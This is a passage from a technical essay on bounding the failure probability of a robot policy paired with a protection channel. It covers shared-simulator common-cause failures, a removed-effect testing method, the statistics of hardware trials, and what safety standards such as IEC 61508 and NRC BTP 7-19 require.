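Eckhardt and Lee's problem of hard inputs doesn't arise, because the worst-case assumption already allows the two parts to fail on exactly the same inputs. With the policy's failure rate from the earlier example and a 5 percent chance that the channel is imperfect, the bound is

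0.00599 × 0.05 = 3.0 × 10⁻⁴

That is 30 failures in 100,000 runs, compared with 375 for the shared channel and 599 with no channel.

Perfection is a lot to ask of a robot's fallback, since a hard enough push will knock over any humanoid. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement. They call a channel quasi-perfect if it fails with a probability of at most some tiny number ε. If q is now the probability that the channel is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

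P(system fails) ≤ ε · (1 − q) + p · q

With ε = 10⁻⁴, the example gives 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. Zhao and colleagues suggest this ε for a reactor that might need its protection system 100 times in 50 years. A robot that makes thousands of runs would need a much smaller ε for its channel to be practically perfect.

### Why a proof in the simulator does not earn the 5 percent

Proving that the channel never fails in the training simulator would not justify the 5 percent. In the earlier example, 1 percent of runs involve physics missing from the simulator, and the proof would cover only the other 99 percent. It would rule out about 0.2 failures in 100,000 runs, leaving the 375 that involve missing physics, more than 12 times as many as the bound appears to allow.

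The bound is still correct, but the builder has used the wrong q. A channel that fails when the motors are hot is imperfect, even if a complete proof shows that it works when they are cool. Its q is 1, so the bound is just the policy's own failure rate, 599 in 100,000. To justify a q of 5 percent, the builder needs to be 95 percent sure that nothing the real robot will encounter can make the channel fail.

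Littlewood and Rushby call the conditions that a monitor checks "internal models of an external reality". Such a model may fit some situations better than others, so they treat its accuracy as a matter of reliability and not as part of the monitor's perfection. A forecast of whether a robot can recover is a model of this kind.

Shared doubt is a further problem. If the policy fails more often than expected, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the task, and so trust the channel less too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that the two parts share a fault:

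P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · p · q

This formula assumes that a shared fault makes every run fail. In a nuclear plant, they think C might be as low as 10⁻⁵. For a robot whose policy and channel came from one simulator, even a 1 percent doubt would raise the bound to 1.03 percent, above the policy's own failure rate. The bound is therefore useful mainly for a channel that shares very little with the policy. Shared sensors count too, so a separate fallback that uses the policy's depth camera needs its own allowance for that camera's failures.

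### Needless activations

The bound covers only failures that the protection channel should have prevented. Littlewood and Rushby count the harm from needless activations separately, multiplying their frequency by the damage each one does.

Their example is American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, so proving that its software matched the design would not have helped.

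For a robot, the damage from false alarms depends mostly on the fallback. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in 1 percent of runs, or 1,000 in 100,000. If the fallback is a balancing policy that falls in 2 percent of needless takeovers, it adds 20 falls, not far below the 30 failures that the bound allows. If the fallback cuts power to a standing biped, every false alarm causes a fall, and the resulting 1,000 falls exceed the 599 failures of the policy without protection.

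## How to test for linked failures and how much testing can prove

Robot experiments so far have mostly counted completed runs or measured one part at a time, so they can't show how often a policy and its protection channel fail together because of the same missing physics. A tester can measure this directly by deleting a known effect from a simulator.

### The removed-effect experiment

Suppose a detailed simulator includes motor heating, joint play (looseness in the gears) and soft ground. The tester makes a reduced copy in which the motors never heat up, and then takes these steps:

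1. Train the policy, detector and fallback in the reduced copy, with the usual domain randomization, and set the alarm threshold there.
2. Run all three in the full simulator, where the motors do heat up. Repeat the same runs with heating switched off, for comparison.
3. Log policy failures, missed or late alarms, and failed recoveries separately.
4. Replace the detector with one from an independent source and repeat the runs. Do the same with the fallback alone, and then with both.
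5. Restore heating to the copy, remove joint play instead, and start again. Then do the same for soft ground.
6. Confirm a sample of the results on a real robot.

Unlike the engines in a sim-to-sim test, these two simulators differ in only one effect, so the cause of any extra failures is clear.

Logging each component's failures separately is hard because a fall alone doesn't show which component caused it. A simulator helps because it can save the robot's exact state and restart from it. The tester first lets the policy run to the end, recording any alarm without acting on it. Suppose the robot falls at 14 seconds. If no alarm came before the fall, the detector missed the failure. If an alarm came at 13.5 seconds, the tester restarts from that moment with the fallback in control. If the robot still falls, the tester restarts from the same moment with a reference fallback trained in the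 full simulator. If the reference fallback saves the robot, the original fallback was at fault. Otherwise the alarm probably came too late, although an even better fallback might have saved the robot.

After a missed alarm, the tester can check the fallback by forcing a handover a second before the fall. When the policy keeps the robot upright, the tester can restart partway through, shove the robot hard enough that it would fall under the policy, and record whether the protection channel saves the robot. Every run then gives a result for both the policy and the channel. A good fallback must be able to survive the shove, or the channel will look worse than it is.

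Motors take tens of minutes to heat up, so most runs can start with hot motors. A few should start cold and continue until the motors are hot, because gradual warming may be harder to detect than constant heat.

The replacement parts can use recordings from the full simulator instead of hardware logs, provided the recordings are as short and ordinary as real logs would be.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), an overview of standards work, explains why hardware tests are still necessary. Cost and time limit them to far fewer situations than a simulator can cover, but they can uncover problems that nobody anticipated, and they include effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops. The tester could choose ten hot-motor runs in which the full simulator predicts a fall and ten in which it predicts a rescue, then repeat them with a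 real robot in a safety harness. If the outcomes don't match the predictions, the full simulator is a poor guide to how the parts fail.

### Why each effect needs its own results

These invented results show what happens when a tester pools the runs. The last column gives the number of joint failures expected if the policy and the channel failed independently:

| Effect missing from training | Runs | Policy failed | Channel failed | Both failed | Both, if independent |
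|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Motor heating | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Joint play | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All runs | 3,000 | 520 | 650 | 211 | 113 |

Over all the runs, the policy and the channel fail together almost twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, because both fail more often when the motors are hot. Within each condition, they fail together exactly as often as independent failures would, so a tester who looked only at the hot-motor runs would find no link.

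Pooling can also hide a link. Suppose another robot's policy fails in 400 of 1,000 runs on soft ground and its channel fails in 100. Both fail in 90 runs, compared with 40 expected by chance. In another 1,000 runs with joint play, the policy fails in 100, the channel fails in 400, and both fail in 40, the number expected by chance. In the pooled results, both fail in 130 runs, compared with 125 expected by chance, so the strong link on soft ground is barely visible.

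The pooled failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. In the table, a third of the runs have hot motors, and the system fails in 7 percent of all runs. If heating and joint play each affect only 1 percent of runs in normal use, the system fails in about 0.3 percent of runs. Bishop and Strigini (2014) make the same point about software in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*. A program's failure rate can change when it moves to a different setting. With separate results for each effect, a builder can redo this calculation for a warehouse, a farm or a hospital.

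### Effects that nobody has modelled

The tester can remove only effects that someone has already thought to include in the detailed simulator. The experiment provides no information about effects missing from both copies.

A channel that copes with several removed effects probably has some ability to handle surprises, especially if its builders didn't know which effects the tester would remove. Builders who expect a heating test can add a temperature limit. But even a blind test uses a biased sample, because engineers tend to model effects that have already caused trouble or are easy to put into equations. The unknown effects may be quite different.

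### The 3/n rule

Hardware trials include the unknown effects, at least those that occur during the trials. To see how much they can prove, suppose the policy and the channel fail together with probability p in each trial. The chance of at least one joint failure in n trials is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, use this formula for programs that receive many inputs. If a tester sees no joint failure, the highest plausible p is the one that would give such a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

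(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials without a joint failure, for example, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent.

In the earlier calculation, a builder who assumed independence predicted a joint failure rate of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure takes 3/(7.2 × 10⁻⁵), or about 42,000, trials without a joint failure. One robot would need 88 days of continuous running if each trial took three minutes, and more than a year and a half if each took 20 minutes, long enough for the motors to heat up. If one joint failure occurred, the test would need about 66,000 trials in total.

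The trials also need the same mix of floors, loads and temperatures as normal use. A simulator could run 42,000 trials quickly, but the resulting limit would apply only to the simulated robot.

It takes much less testing to expose a strong link. The robot with a shared channel in the earlier example failed in 375 of 100,000 runs. It would still have a 69 percent chance of completing 100 representative trials without a joint failure, so 100 clean trials would be weak evidence against a link. But in runs that involved the physics missing from the simulator, it failed 37.5 percent of the time. If the tester knows that the problem is heat, ten runs with hot motors have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one joint failure.

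If hot motors occur in at most 1 percent of normal runs, about 420 clean hot-motor runs are enough to bound their contribution at 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. But these tests don't cover the other 99 percent of runs, which may contain effects nobody has identified.

The count starts again whenever the builder retrains one of the parts. Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the improvement after each correction. In one program they examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over six versions. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours. Removing the last bug alone would take about 42 years of testing, even if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal operation. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining can introduce new failures as well as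 remove old ones.

### Why experiments can't establish independence for very rare failures

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argue that when the required failure rate is very low, a builder can't avoid these trials by measuring each part's failure rate separately, showing that the failures are independent, and multiplying the rates.

Their example is a majority vote among three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails within an hour is

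3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

Unless the programs fail independently, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. To justify a figure below 1 percent, an engineer would have to show that no two programs fail together more often than the system is allowed to fail. That takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

In another example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose these programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

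Experiments can still disprove independence when failures are common enough to observe, as Knight and Leveson's did. But finding that programs that fail often do so independently doesn't prove that much more reliable programs would too.

Butler and Finelli were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, where the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. A robot's target of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ per run is easier to test. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, which takes 30,000 trials by the 3/n rule. The robot's target takes 42,000, which is large but not unreasonable.

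Large fleets need much lower rates. At a rate of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand robots that each make 20 runs a day would have about 1.4 joint failures a day. If the operator can accept only one a year, the rate has to be below one in 7.3 million runs, and showing that by testing would take about 22 million trials.

### Bounds that don't assume independence

A builder can also calculate the worst case. If the policy's average failure rate is a and the channel's is b, then

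P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

because two parts can't fail together more often than either fails. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the corresponding limits for the probability that several components all succeed, and shows that components can actually reach those limits. Average failure rates alone therefore can't give a tighter bound. In the earlier example, the policy's rate is 0.00599 and the shared channel's is about 0.0095, so the bound is 599 failures in 100,000 runs. On this evidence alone, the channel might be useless.

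Knowing how the failure rates vary between conditions gives a better bound. Bishop and Strigini consider two programs developed in the same way, and show that their joint failure rate is at most the average rate of one program times its rate on the hardest input. The same reasoning works for a policy and a channel:

P(system fails) ≤ (policy's average rate) × (channel's worst rate in any condition)

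The shared channel fails in 75 percent of runs with the missing physics, so the bound is 0.00599 × 0.75, or about 449 failures in 100,000 runs. The true figure is 375. Like the robot formula, this bound assumes that chance failures within each condition are unrelated.

Bishop and Strigini also derive a limit on the joint failure rate from how much difficulty varies between inputs. If the hardest input is k times as likely to cause a failure as the easiest, and failures are reasonably rare, the joint failure rate is at most (k + 1)²/(4k) times what independence predicts. In data from about 3,000 programs for a simple mathematical problem, k was 2.25, so the rate could be at most 17 percent above the prediction. With k = 100, it could be about 26 times the prediction. Multiplying failure rates is therefore fairly safe for parts that are about equally reliable everywhere, but not for parts that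 are excellent on dry floors and poor on wet ones.

Bishop and Strigini acknowledged that engineers had no credible way to estimate these difficulties for a particular safety system. The removed-effect experiment would provide estimates for known effects, but an unknown effect might disable the channel completely. The channel's worst failure rate would then be 100 percent, and the bound would return to 599.

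The bound by Littlewood and Rushby depends instead on the probability that the channel has any flaw. Testing can disprove a claim that the channel is flawless much more easily than it can support one. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure disproves the claim and that engineers must then replace the whole channel. One failed rescue with hot motors would therefore rule out this bound for a robot whose motors may get that hot.

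They also describe a British practice of capping reliability claims. Assessors commonly reject any claim that a system's failure probability is below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence, because some doubt about shared causes always remains.

### What safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems. Its second edition, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The draft of the third edition's Part 2 includes a mandatory annex on common-cause failure analysis, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025).

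To quantify such failures, engineers can use Part 6 of IEC 61508 to estimate β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate. If each component fails with probability q, both fail together with a probability of about βq. But the summary in iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-6:2025* (2025) describes these methods as covering hardware-related failures, and a wrong assumption in a simulator is not a hardware fault.

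The rules on development tools are more relevant. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists a new reference to off-line support tools, which are used during development but don't run in the finished system. A training simulator could be one. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the third edition largely refers readers to outside guidance on AI.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, requires an analysis of dependent failures when a design relies on independence. Dependent failures include those with a common cause and those in which one part's failure makes another fail.

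The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems in nuclear plants, comes closer to the problem of a shared simulator. If an applicant relies on diversity to rule out a common-cause failure, each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function without the others. The parts may not share resources such as power supplies or memory if the loss of one could disable the safety function. They also may not share engineering tools "whose failure could affect both or all portions".

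A simulator that trains both a policy and its fallback is clearly an engineering tool, though the guidance doesn't name simulators here. A builder could argue that a simulator with missing physics hasn't failed, since it works as its designers intended. That argument seems weak, because the effect on the robot is the same whether the simulator has failed or is working as intended.

Under the same guidance, an applicant can instead rule out a common-cause failure by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs. This is practical only for very simple devices. The crash monitor that Robertson and Manghwani built for a quadcopter has six inputs. If each had just 100 possible values, there would be 10¹² combinations, which would take 12 days to test at a million a second. There would be 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of ten readings.

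The NRC also accepts a backup that performs a different function from the main system, provided the applicant documents why the same cause is unlikely to disable both. This would suit a robot whose fallback is to kneel or brake instead of continuing to walk. The guidance warns against relying only on a published method for scoring diversity, because nobody has benchmarked it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024) reproduces an international technical report on AI in safety systems, which gives advice but sets no requirements. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different teams, training data, sensors and kinds of AI. The list doesn't mention simulators, but two networks trained on separate runs of one simulator would have only superficially different training data.

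The report also describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, but Ahmed and Begum's five copies are a counterexample.

A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part includes in its scope the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists the third part, which covers examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

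For redundant networks, the current report suggests demonstrating "through simulation" that no common-cause failures exist. A demonstration in the training simulator would miss failures caused by that simulator's errors, just as a proof in it would. A simulator with additional effects, as in the removed-effect experiment, could at least reveal failures caused by those effects.
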